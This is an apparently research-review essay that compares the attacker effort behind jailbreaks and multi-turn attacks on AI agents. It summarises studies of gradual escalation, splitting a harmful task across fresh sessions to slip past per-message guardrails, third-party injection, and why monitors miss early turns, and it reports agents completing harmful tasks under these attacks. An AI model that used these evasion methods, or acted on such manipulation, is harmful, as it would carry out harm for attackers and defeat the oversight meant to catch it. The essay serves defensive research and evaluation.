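The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the cost of a jailbreak in money. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost there at more than $14,200.

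In survival analysis, that last figure would be called a censored observation. It is a lower limit for this search method, and it doesn't show how much more effort an attacker would need or whether a different method would take less. The tests also covered published jailbreak techniques in general, so they don't show how much effort a multi-turn attack takes.

An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, whereas MAPA searches again for every request. The attacker pays the $58 for the universal jailbreak once, and each later request needs only the queries to run it. MM-Plan falls between the two because it needs a lot of training at the start, then a short new conversation for each request.

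Dollar figures are easy for a company or regulator to understand, and they allow comparisons between attacks that use different units. But they depend on token prices as well as defences. If two models resist equally well and one charges twice as much per token, the same search will cost more on that model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats a higher attack cost as the sign of a better-defended model. Token prices are unlikely to explain much of the more than hundredfold gap between Grok and the two strongest models, but they could affect closer comparisons.

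### Attacker effort in the industry's severity rating

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do by other means, and capability scope measures how many kinds of cyberattack it supports. Ease of discovery and ease of deployment estimate how likely people are to find the jailbreak and use it.

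Attacker effort affects the score mainly through ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores 0 on this if finding it takes heavy spending on tokens, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Ease of deployment is 0 if skilled people have to steer the attack and 3 if a novice can start it and leave it to run.

The framework therefore measures effort only in broad grades, and its published scores don't include turns, target queries or attempts. Two fully automated attacks could both score 3 for deployment even if one takes three queries and the other takes 34, although the second gives the provider far more chances to notice it. Unlike a single figure for queries per success, the framework does separate the work of finding a jailbreak from the work of using it. This suits multi-turn attacks, since many of their turns seem to go into finding messages that work.

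The capability a jailbreak adds sets both a floor and a ceiling for its overall rating, so an attack that takes very little effort still gets a low rating if it produces nothing beyond what existing tools offer. Static tests, by contrast, usually count every harmful reply as one success, even if the attacker could have found the same material elsewhere.

The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the draft aimed to help companies and governments discuss these risks. *Explained* (Kumari) reports that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings until then.

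## What each exchange costs when the model is an agent

The query counts for MAPA, MM-Plan and the other attacks come from chat tests, where an extra query costs the attacker little. When the target model is an agent, an extra exchange can take minutes, cost far more and cause irreversible changes.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It observes its environment, chooses an action, carries the action out and observes the result. For an agent that operates a computer, the observation is usually a screenshot and the action is a click, some typing or a command. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write this as a growing history. If x is the task, oₜ the observation at step t and aₜ the action the agent takes in response, the agent chooses aₜ after reading

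hₜ = (x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The environment then produces oₜ₊₁. The loop stops when the agent finishes the task, fails or reaches a step limit T. One run of the loop from start to finish is an episode.

In a chat, the user's messages alternate with the model's replies. An agent may receive one instruction at the start and then read only its own actions and their results for many steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, gives the agent a high-level goal for each task, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task. The results of an agent's actions can contain emails, web pages and pictures from people other than the user.

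### What one more exchange uses up

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading agents of that year on 39 tasks from the original OSWorld test. One task took the faster agent 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took at most about 3% of the time. Calls to the models that plan each action and check the result took nearly all the rest. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent rereads its whole history, including old screenshots, at every step.

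In one failed task, an agent got stuck and repeated the same step 18 times, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. MAPA averaged 16.5 target queries per request against Qwen2.5-VL, so an attack of that length on such an agent could take about as much time and money.

The cost per step varies widely between models. Dividing the average costs in *OSWorld 2.0* by the average number of steps gives about $0.70 per step for Claude Opus 4.8, $0.27 for GPT-5.5 and less than a cent for MiniMax M3. An attacker could pay less, because these runs used extended reasoning and Opus carried out nearly five actions per step. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a whole MM-Plan chat conversation with a commercial model costs about one cent.

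Changes to the environment are harder to compare with anything in a chat. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course partway through a task, divides an agent's state into an epistemic state, which is what the agent has read and concluded, and a world state, which is what it has changed outside its history. Whoever runs the agent can always restore an earlier epistemic state by cutting off the end of the history, but can undo only some changes to the world state. The time and tokens already spent cannot be recovered in either case.

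*Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that use apps, sorts actions into three classes by how far they can be undone. An agent can completely reverse a tick in a form it hasn't submitted. It can't unsend a mistaken notification, but it can send a cancellation. It can't undo a completed payment or restore a deleted account archive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, and the default version of its safety check asks for permission before any action in the three least recoverable ones.

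Few systems can roll back an agent's actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and some of those mechanisms restore only the agent's stored memory.

An attacker may not care about lasting damage, since someone else suffers it. The damage affects the attack only if it alerts somebody or changes the environment so that the next attempt can't work.

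### The argument for a poor fit

These costs suggest that multi-turn jailbreaks suit agents badly. The argument has four premises:

1. Step limits are tight. The attack and the harmful task both have to fit within a fixed number of steps.
2. Search needs retries and resets. Many attacks succeed by discarding failed messages or starting again, which an agent's environment may not allow.
3. Each exchange leaves a record. Defenders can examine the agent's actions as well as the text of its replies.
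4. An attacker who controls only content that the agent reads often cannot hold a conversation with it.

If all four are true, success rates from chat tests overstate the threat to agents, because the tests give attackers retries and feedback they would lack in practice.

Papers tend to make only part of this argument. *M2S* (2025) criticises multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers for the labour and time they take, but it is about chat. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on testing models with multi-turn attacks, lists limits that attackers often face on deployed models, including usage quotas, caps on session length, triggers for review and checks that end suspicious conversations.

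Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, come closest to making the argument for agents, but for a different reason. They ran three multi-turn attacks against a model with and without tools. Crescendo and X-Teaming did worse when the model had tools, and they suggest that tool calls "interrupt the narrative continuity required for gradual steering". ActorAttack did better, so they don't treat tools as a general protection.

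Dou and Yang's text-only tests support the premise about retries. Their version of X-Teaming succeeded on 47 requests that the original version failed on, and in 36 of those cases the attacker had rolled back part of the conversation first. Dou and Yang think that failed attempts left in the conversation history make the target model more resistant. The rollbacks may not explain all 36 successes, since the original version succeeded on 25 requests that the new one failed on. The need for retries also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues banned restarts in MT-JailBench, Crescendo succeeded almost as often against GPT-5.

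### A worked example with published step limits

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, tested agents on 149 computer tasks in which the screen changes between actions. They limited most agents to 50 steps and repeated some tests with a limit of 15. If an attacker used MAPA on such an agent, each query took one step, and nobody could restart the episode, the average attack of 16.5 queries would exceed the 15-step limit and use a third of the 50-step limit.

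Other tests allow many more steps. One agent in the study by Abhyankar and colleagues had a limit of 100. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of long tasks on several kinds of device, allows 300 steps for a task on one device and up to 650 for a task across devices. *OSWorld 2.0* allows 500 in its main test.

| Step limit | Test | Average MAPA attack (16.5 queries) | Finished conversation only (at most 5 turns) |
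|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Liu and colleagues, lower limit | 110% of limit | 33% |
| 50 | Liu and colleagues, usual limit | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | Abhyankar and colleagues, one agent | 17% | 5% |
| 300 | *OS-Omni*, one device | 6% | 2% |
| 500 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 3% | 1% |

The last column applies to an attacker who has already found messages that work and only has to repeat them. Even the 15-step limit allows enough steps for that. It would also allow enough for MM-Plan's conversations, which averaged three to eight turns depending on the target model.

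The number of queries varies a lot around the average. With three replies per turn, an attack that succeeds at the second turn without redoing anything takes six queries, well within the 50-step limit. Against Llama-3.2-Vision, attacks averaged 34.3 queries, or 69% of that limit.

The harmful task needs steps too. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a person needs an average of about 13 actions for a spreadsheet task in OSWorld, and they estimate that the best agents take at least 2.7 times as many. At that rate, the agent would need about 36 steps, slightly more than the 33 of 50 that remain after an average attack on Qwen. The 2.7 figure is probably too high, since it comes from a score that is also lowered by failed tasks. Tasks in most other applications need far fewer actions, so an attacker would usually have enough steps left.

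Testers choose these limits for their own purposes, and a deployed agent may have a different limit or none. Reaching a limit doesn't always end the task. On OSWorld, the agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) clears its memory after 100 steps and continues in the same environment. Losing the earlier exchanges could weaken a gradual attack, but any changes the agent has already made to the environment remain.

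### A malicious user can get around most of the limits

The argument depends heavily on who the attacker is. A malicious user gives the agent its instructions and wants it to do something harmful. A third party can influence the agent only through content it reads while working for an honest user. *CORA* (2026), a paper on safeguards for phone agents, calls these "misuse" and "injection", and *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, calls them user-side and web-side attacks.

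A malicious user can usually start again. Zhu and colleagues measure agents on ordinary tasks by Pass@(K, T), the probability that at least one of K fresh tries succeeds within T steps. The same measure works for attacks if success means that the agent did something harmful. A step limit restricts T but not K, so the attacker can keep making fresh tries. However, repeated jailbreak attempts have helped less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In their agent tests, Talokar and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who has a fixed number of strategies, with a fixed number of turns and a separate history for each.

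The worked example also assumed that each query uses one environment step, but for a malicious user the number can be much lower or much higher. An agent that refuses in words has taken no action, so a failed message may use no environment steps. This matters because most of MAPA's queries are discarded tries. However, some software counts every call to the model as a step, so a refusal would use up part of the limit. A message that works can start hundreds of steps without further effort from the attacker.

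Someone attacking a robot can search for a jailbreak before the robot moves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, used an attack that revises its instruction over ten rounds. The attack tests its instructions on the model that plans the robot's actions, and a judge scores the plans, so the search takes no environment steps. Irreversible actions can occur only when the robot carries out a plan.

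Records deter malicious users less than the argument implies. A chat provider can already see every query, including the discarded ones, so an agent adds only the traces of its actions. If the user runs an open model on their own computer, the provider sees nothing, and the remaining traces are on other people's systems, such as the website the agent visited. More actions do give a guardrail more chances to intervene, but Wang and colleagues note that guardrails that check actions one by one may do so only after the robot has carried out part of the harmful sequence.

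The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the agent loop, arguing that its many rounds of interaction offer attackers "an opportunity for gradual manipulation". This is most plausible for a malicious user with a long session. That attacker mainly spends more time and money, which may matter little if the harmful task is valuable enough.

### A third party rarely gets a second message

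The argument is much stronger when the attacker is a third party. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on protecting web agents, defines this attacker as someone who controls some of the content on a page the agent visits but has no special access to the user, the agent or the site. The attacker might control only an advertisement or a comment, and mainly uses prompt injection.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), which studies attacks on the memory of personal agents, calls its version of this attack "strictly one-shot". The third-party attacker doesn't know when the agent will read the content or what task it will be doing, and can't see the reaction and adjust. A gradual attack needs at least two messages, and the later ones usually depend on the replies. The attacker also can't delete a refusal from the agent's history or restart the user's task.

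Some third parties have more opportunities than this. An agent that manages a user's email may exchange several messages with the same stranger, who could try to build up a conversation. In ten of its tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* sends the agent relevant messages while it works. Agents often miss information that arrives this way, which would hinder an attacker as well as an honest sender. A third party can also place the same content where many agents will read it, which raises K but doesn't let the third party send any of them a second message.

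An attacker can get feedback between runs instead of within one. *ANGLER* (2026) tests web agents against an attacker who learns after each full run how far the attack got, then changes the content for the next run. An outsider could get similar feedback by practising on a copy of the agent. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* assumes the attacker builds such a copy and tests content on it many times before the single real delivery. The search then uses none of the victim's steps and leaves no record with the victim's provider. But the attacker doesn't know which model the real agent runs on, what is in its memory or what rules the user has set, so content that works on the copy may fail on the real agent.

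A third party may not need a jailbreak to manipulate an agent. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets the agent to break an explicit safety policy. An injected instruction that only redirects an authorised task, for example by changing which file the agent sends, falls outside that definition. The action may look acceptable to the model, so the attacker may have no refusal to overcome through a gradual conversation.

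## Experiments with gradual attacks on agents

If multi-turn jailbreaks are poorly suited to agents, an attacker should gain little from extra turns once the target model has tools, and any gain should take many interactions. Experiments published since late 2025 give mixed evidence for this. The results depend mostly on whether the agent would have refused the plain request and whether the attack was designed for agents.

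### When extra turns add little

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) sets up conversations between two models. One, the operator, is an agent with access to simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The other, the attacker, has no tools and tries to get the operator to do something it would normally refuse, such as disclosing private data. The attacker is a third party that the operator talks to as part of its job. An attack succeeds if the operator takes the forbidden action, which software can check without a judge.

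Nellessen and Kachman used reinforcement learning to train a small open model as an attacker. On 41 difficult tasks that it had not seen in training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time against an operator built on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model. During training, success rates peaked at 73.1% for an attacker limited to one message and 77.4% for one allowed three turns, a difference equivalent to fewer than two of the 41 tasks. Both attackers settled on sending a single short message, and the three-turn attacker did not learn to persuade the operator gradually.

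This is the most direct evidence that extra turns are unnecessary against an agent, but it comes from one operator, and three turns leave little room for a gradual approach. Nellessen and Kachman also tried the single-turn attacker on operators it had not trained against. It succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but at most 1% on Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. This test included only the single-turn attacker, so it doesn't show whether more turns would help against the agents that resisted. In chat tests, gradual escalation mattered most on models that were harder to jailbreak.

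Talokar and colleagues ran X-Teaming, a chat attack, on agents. They gave it five attempts at each task in AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to complete harmful tasks with tools. AgentHarm scores an agent from 0 to 100 by how many handwritten checks it satisfies, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. An agent built on Qwen3-Next scored 27.0 under X-Teaming and 35.1 when it received the harmful request in a single message. On GPT-5.1, the scores were 5.0 and 24.3.

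In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, X-Teaming succeeded on 61.5% of 390 cases, while a single message asking for the final harmful step succeeded on 72.8%. The researchers had to limit the agent to one tool call per turn under X-Teaming and scored the two attacks with different judges, so the comparison probably understates X-Teaming's effectiveness. Still, both studies are consistent with Dou and Yang's finding that X-Teaming did worse when the target model had tools. A likely reason is that a chat attack aims for harmful text, which an agent can supply without taking the harmful action.

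### Agents that comply with a plain request

A gradual attack adds little if the agent complies with a plain request. Nellessen and Kachman cite a 2024 finding by Kumar and colleagues that refusals learned in chat training do not reliably carry over to agents.

Their baselines suggest that persuasion can be counterproductive. They ran two untrained attackers, one given only its goal and the rules of the conversation, and one also given instructions about role, strategy and stealth. Against DeepSeek V3.1, the plain attacker succeeded 26.1% of the time and the strategic one 9.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 40.7% and 28.3%. Both attackers nearly always failed against GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku.

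How often agents comply with a plain request also depends on the request. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave three agents harmful tasks from three benchmarks, stating each task in full in one message. Two of the benchmarks, OpenAgentSafety and MT-AgentRisk, are from earlier work, and the third, DecompBench, is their own.

| Tasks, each given in one message | GPT-5-mini refused / completed | Claude Haiku 4.5 refused / completed | Qwen3-Coder-30B refused / completed |
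|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety (99 tasks) | 24.2% / 58.6% | 29.3% / 30.3% | 11.1% / 65.7% |
| MT-AgentRisk (365 tasks) | 46.0% / 32.6% | 54.5% / 31.8% | 20.3% / 29.6% |
| DecompBench (253 tasks) | 88.3% / 0% | 90.4% / 0% | 23.8% / 15.7% |

The rates don't add up to 100% because agents also fail for technical reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 29% of the tasks in OpenAgentSafety and 90% in DecompBench, so no single figure can describe how much weaker an agent's refusals are than a chat model's. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates on DecompBench to its more harmful tasks. An attacker may need only one message for a task like those in OpenAgentSafety, but will probably need another approach for a task like those in DecompBench.

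### An attack designed for agents

Talokar and colleagues also tested STING, an automated multi-turn attack they designed for agents. They used 176 AgentHarm prompts, which cover 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. STING made up to ten attempts per prompt, each with a new plan and up to ten turns, and stopped at the first success. Its AgentHarm score for a prompt is the highest from any attempt. The success rates in the table count a prompt as a success only if STING completed every stage of its plan. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are averages of two published figures. The last column is derived.

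| Agent | Single request (score) | X-Teaming, 5 attempts (score) | STING, 5 attempts (score) | STING, 10 attempts (score) | STING success rate, 10 attempts | STING turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85.2% | 17–117 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 47–147 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 59.7% | 68–168 |
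| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44.3% | 126–226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 28.8% | 247–347 |

STING roughly doubled the scores of Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-Next scored 79.2 on harmless versions of the AgentHarm tasks, so its 72.7 under STING was close to the most it could do. On Gemini 3 Flash, the five-point gain was within the margin of error.

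The comparison with a single request favours STING, because STING gets up to ten attempts and only the best one counts. Testing ten rewordings of the plain request would have been fairer. Extra attempts alone don't guarantee a high score, though, since X-Teaming had five and scored lower than the single request on every agent.

The discovery curves show the share of prompts that succeed within a given number of attempts. The agents rank in the same order at every number of attempts, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to jailbreak and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. STING reached 87% to 94% of its ten-attempt score within five attempts.

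The success rates put bounds on how many turns STING needs per success. An attempt ends when STING completes its plan or runs out of turns, so a prompt that never succeeds takes 10 attempts × 10 turns = 100 turns. If q is the share of prompts that succeed, the average prompt takes between 100(1 − q) and 100 turns, and dividing by q gives the turns per success. The lower bound leaves out the turns STING spent on prompts that succeeded.

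For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lower bound is 71.2 / 0.288 = 247 turns. MAPA, the chat attack with images, took 16 to 37 target queries per success, though against much weaker models. A turn with an agent can include several environment steps. Abhyankar and colleagues timed a computer-use agent at 48 seconds per step, and at that rate 247 turns of one step each would take more than three hours. Mia and colleagues note in their survey that several attacks on an agent's planning need substantial interaction or search, as STING does.

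These interaction counts support the poor-fit argument for resistant agents, but STING doesn't need everything the argument assumes. It needs no rollback within an attempt, because it leaves failed messages and refusals in the history and continues from there. It does start each new attempt with a fresh history, which is easy in AgentHarm because the benchmark uses its own custom tools. A real system might still be altered by the previous attempt.

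Using a weaker model to plan the attack lowered the average score against Qwen3-Next from 69.7 to 58.8, while replacing the model that writes the messages had little effect. Planning happens before the conversation, so it uses none of the agent's steps.

More attempts can still help after the first ten. Talokar and colleagues repeated the test in seven languages, using the same plans in each, and found that no language was consistently the most effective. Against GPT-5.1, STING succeeded on 44.3% of the prompts in English and 52.8% in Hindi, the highest rate for any single language. It succeeded on 77.3% of the prompts in at least one of the seven languages, with up to 70 attempts, or 700 turns, per prompt.

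### Spreading a task over one conversation

*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), a simulation of conversations between users and agents with tools, reported that GPT-4-turbo agents were more likely to behave unsafely with a malicious user over several turns than in one, on two of the three sets of harmful prompts.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a larger scale. To build the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, they had a model rewrite 365 single-message harmful tasks as conversations with the same goals, averaging 3.19 turns. The multi-turn versions raised attack success rates on all six agents, by 8.8 to 27.1 percentage points, with an average of 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from about 45% to 72%, and GPT-5.2 went from about 37% to 51%.

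Kothamasu and colleagues ran the benchmark on three other agents and also found increases. GPT-5-mini went from 32.6% to 48.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31.8% to 44.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B from 29.6% to 50.7%.

The conversations in MT-AgentRisk are fixed in advance, so the attacker neither reacts to replies nor retries, and the gains don't depend on a large interaction budget. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack used about 3.19 / 0.72 = 4.4 turns per success, compared with 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 for the plain request. An attacker who would accept any of the 365 tasks would therefore use fewer turns by asking directly. The extra turns make more sense for an attacker who wants a task that the agent refuses.

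Li and colleagues also lengthened 70 of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between five and ten turns. The attacks succeeded more often both when they divided the task more finely and when they put unrelated work between the original steps. The second result differs from chat tests, in which repeating a refused request added little, and suggests that agents may lose track of a harmful sequence in a long session. In both cases, however, the harmful steps were still spread over several turns.

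Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, studied longer sessions in a simulated office. Their benchmark has 157 chains of requests, most of them 4 to 20 turns long. Each chain starts with ordinary file edits and later includes a request for a risky change. An attack counts as successful only if a file ends up in a state defined beforehand as unsafe, whatever the agent writes in its reply.

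Across nine models, the attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time. The success rate was lowest against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 20.5%, and highest against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 92.9%. These rates don't separate the effect of the gradual approach from the effect of the risky request. The agents rejected only five of 1,020 harmless control requests.

The software around the model also affected the results. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.3 made the unsafe change only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the unsafe change 24.4% of the time in Claude Code, close to its rate in the benchmark's own software. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent does little work of any kind.

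The STAC study, cited above for its X-Teaming comparison, produced the highest success rates. Its own attack leads to a harmful action through steps that each look harmless. Across 483 cases and eight agents, it succeeded 80.0% of the time on the first turn with the real agent and 91.2% within three turns. In a small pilot with up to ten turns, the rate barely rose after the third. On the 390 cases used for comparison, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the single message.

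Li and colleagues wrote the earlier turns in STAC themselves, and the agent joined only for the last few. They argue that an attacker could do the same through a compromised account or an agent that accepts old message logs, but most attackers don't have that control over the history. The result shows that a cooperative history makes an agent more likely to comply, but not how many queries an attacker would need to produce such a history.

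The attacker in the main test also had full knowledge of the tools and data. When Li and colleagues used live file and browser tools and an attacker who could see only the tools' descriptions, the success rate was 35.5%. That is higher than the 12.5% for an attacker who improvised without a prepared sequence, but the test had only 32 tasks, so the gap is about seven successes. The eight agents in the main test are also older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

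### Splitting a task across separate sessions

Kothamasu and colleagues' DecompBench uses a model to divide each harmful task into an average of six smaller instructions. The agent starts each one with no conversation history, which imitates an attacker who uses a different account for each instruction.

In a chat, such an attack would have nothing to connect its parts except the attacker's own notes. The model's reply rₜ depends on the message qₜ and the history Hₜ₋₁, and here Hₜ₋₁ is empty. An agent also reads and changes an environment. If Eₜ is the state of that environment after instruction t, and A is the agent, then

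(rₜ, Eₜ) = A(qₜ, Eₜ₋₁)

A file that the agent saves while following one instruction is still there for the next, so the environment preserves earlier progress as the conversation history does in an ordinary multi-turn jailbreak. The attack is technically a series of one-message conversations, each of which shows only a small part of the task. Three guardrail models that checked the instructions one at a time labelled about 97% of them as harmless.

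The table compares giving the whole task in one message with splitting it across sessions. The last column shows the average of six instructions divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Succeeded, whole task | Succeeded, split task | Instructions per success, split task (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 12.5 |
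| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 14.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 9.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 18.8 |

This is the strongest evidence against the claim of poor fit. It includes recent frontier models. On six of the seven agents, the plain request almost never works, while splitting the task takes about nine to fourteen instructions per success. An attack also counts as a success only if it makes real changes in the environment. About three quarters of the checks relied on simple rules, and the rest relied partly on a language model.

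Lasting changes carry the task forward in this attack, rather than hindering the attacker as the poor-fit argument assumes. A step limit on each session is also less of an obstacle, because every instruction starts a new session. The attacker still has to keep access to the same environment, which may be difficult with several accounts.

However, agents' mistakes accumulate over split tasks, and most failures came from these mistakes rather than from refusals. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures without a refusal, the first error came in the final third of the instructions. Kothamasu and colleagues reset the environment before every task, but an attacker on a real system would have to work around whatever a failed run had left behind.

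GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models refused more often, but Kothamasu and colleagues also saw them overthink tasks and fail, so better safety training explains only part of the difference.

Splitting a task also takes longer. One run of the full benchmark took about 36 hours with split tasks and 15 hours with whole ones, or 8.5 and 3.6 minutes per task. An attacker with a valuable goal would probably accept about five extra minutes. A weak model without safety training is not a good substitute for a capable agent, since the one in the study refused nothing but completed none of the 253 tasks.

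### Pictures, screens and robots

The attacks in all these experiments consist of typed instructions. Nellessen and Kachman worked only with text and left multimodal inputs to future work, as did Kothamasu and colleagues. The agents in *Boiling the Frog* could only list, read and write files. MT-AgentRisk includes 140 browser tasks, and STAC's live test includes a browser tool, but neither study isolates the effect of what the agent sees on a page. Mia and colleagues point out that current tests of attacks on tool use cover a limited range of agents and tools.

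There appear to be few multi-turn tests of agents that operate a screen or a robot. According to Talokar and colleagues, OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, mainly uses single malicious instructions. The ten rounds in Wang and colleagues' robot experiment only refine a single instruction and don't lead the robot through a series of actions that are harmful in combination.

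Results from text-based agents may not carry over to agents that receive a screenshot after every action. Screenshots raise the cost of a long attack and might also make the agent more likely to refuse, as pictures returned by an image tool did in one chat experiment. None of these studies tested whether screenshots have that effect.

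## Defences that read the whole conversation

A jailbreak that takes many exchanges gives the defender many chances to notice it. Suppose a monitor flags each exchange of an attack with probability d, independently of the others. An attack of n exchanges then passes unflagged with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

Even a weak monitor with d = 0.05 should therefore catch most long attacks. It would miss 86% of three-exchange attacks but only 42% of attacks that take 17 queries, which is about MAPA's average against Qwen2.5-VL.

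The chance of a false flag also grows with the length of a conversation. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless exchange with probability f, independently of the others, it will flag a harmless conversation of n exchanges at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Exchanges | Attack passes unflagged (d = 5%) | Harmless conversation draws a false flag (f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 3% |
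| 5 | 77% | 5% |
| 17 | 42% | 16% |
| 50 | 8% | 39% |

The monitor also has to see every exchange, but the conversation history leaves out discarded attempts. To use those attempts as evidence, a provider has to log every call and link the calls that come from one account.

### Early turns look harmless

The formula treats every exchange as equally suspicious, but in a gradual attack the early ones are less suspicious. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the turn at which its defence first refused an X-Teaming attack. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target model, 18% of first refusals came at turn 1, 56% at turn 2 and 26% later. A constant 18% chance of refusal per turn would have put only about 15% at turn 2 (0.82 × 0.18). With Llama-3-8B, the shares were 29%, 62% and 9%.

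If dₜ is the chance of a flag at turn t, the attack goes unflagged with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ). Ten opening turns with dₜ close to zero hardly change this product, so a long attack is easier to catch than a short one only if many of its turns show some sign of harm.

Attacks also differ in how often they trigger the monitor. If half never trigger it and the other half trigger it 10% of the time per exchange, the average is still 5%, but 58% of 17-exchange attacks pass instead of 42%. Retries have a similar effect, because a monitor that misses one wording of a message will probably miss the next.

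### Checking one message or reply at a time

Ordinary guardrails screen each message separately, and multi-turn attacks often get past them. Choi and colleagues' MAPA succeeded 75% of the time against Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also missed most of MM-Plan's attacks.

Guardrails for text do somewhat better, but still let many attacks through. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Three guardrails that check messages and replies one at a time lowered the average to between 40.4% and 48.1%.

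Das and colleagues built FragGuard to defend against their own attack, which puts written requests in pictures. FragGuard screens only the target model's reply. It splits the reply into fragments of equal length, and three language models score each fragment for harmfulness. If any score exceeds a threshold, the user receives a fixed refusal instead. Splitting the reply helps to find a harmful passage inside a long harmless text.

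FragGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 91.5% to 0.96% on LLaVA-7B and from 77.3% to 8.1% on GPT-4o. Most of the reduction came from screening the reply at all, since the rates fell to 4.4% and 13.5% when the same three models scored the whole reply at once. Because FragGuard ignores earlier replies, it could still miss harmful material that an attacker collects in small pieces.

Das and colleagues tested FragGuard's effect on harmless use with a single question about a harmless picture, so its rate of false refusals is unknown. There are two reasons to expect a high rate. First, a single high score blocks the reply. A reply of ten fragments receives 30 scores, so if each had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly high, FragGuard would block 14% of harmless replies of that length. Second, 200 of the 520 test requests are for things like legal opinions or health advice. The attack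 on LLaVA-7B failed on 44 requests, so it succeeded on at least 156 of these 200. FragGuard blocked all but five of the successful attacks in the whole test, including at least 151 on these subjects, and might also block replies to ordinary users who ask about their health.

### Training a guardrail on conversations with pictures

*LLaVAShield* takes in the whole dialogue, including the user's images, and a list of safety policies. It rates the user's side and the assistant's side separately as safe or unsafe, names any policy that either violated, and gives a reason. An operator can therefore see that a user is attacking even while the assistant is still refusing.

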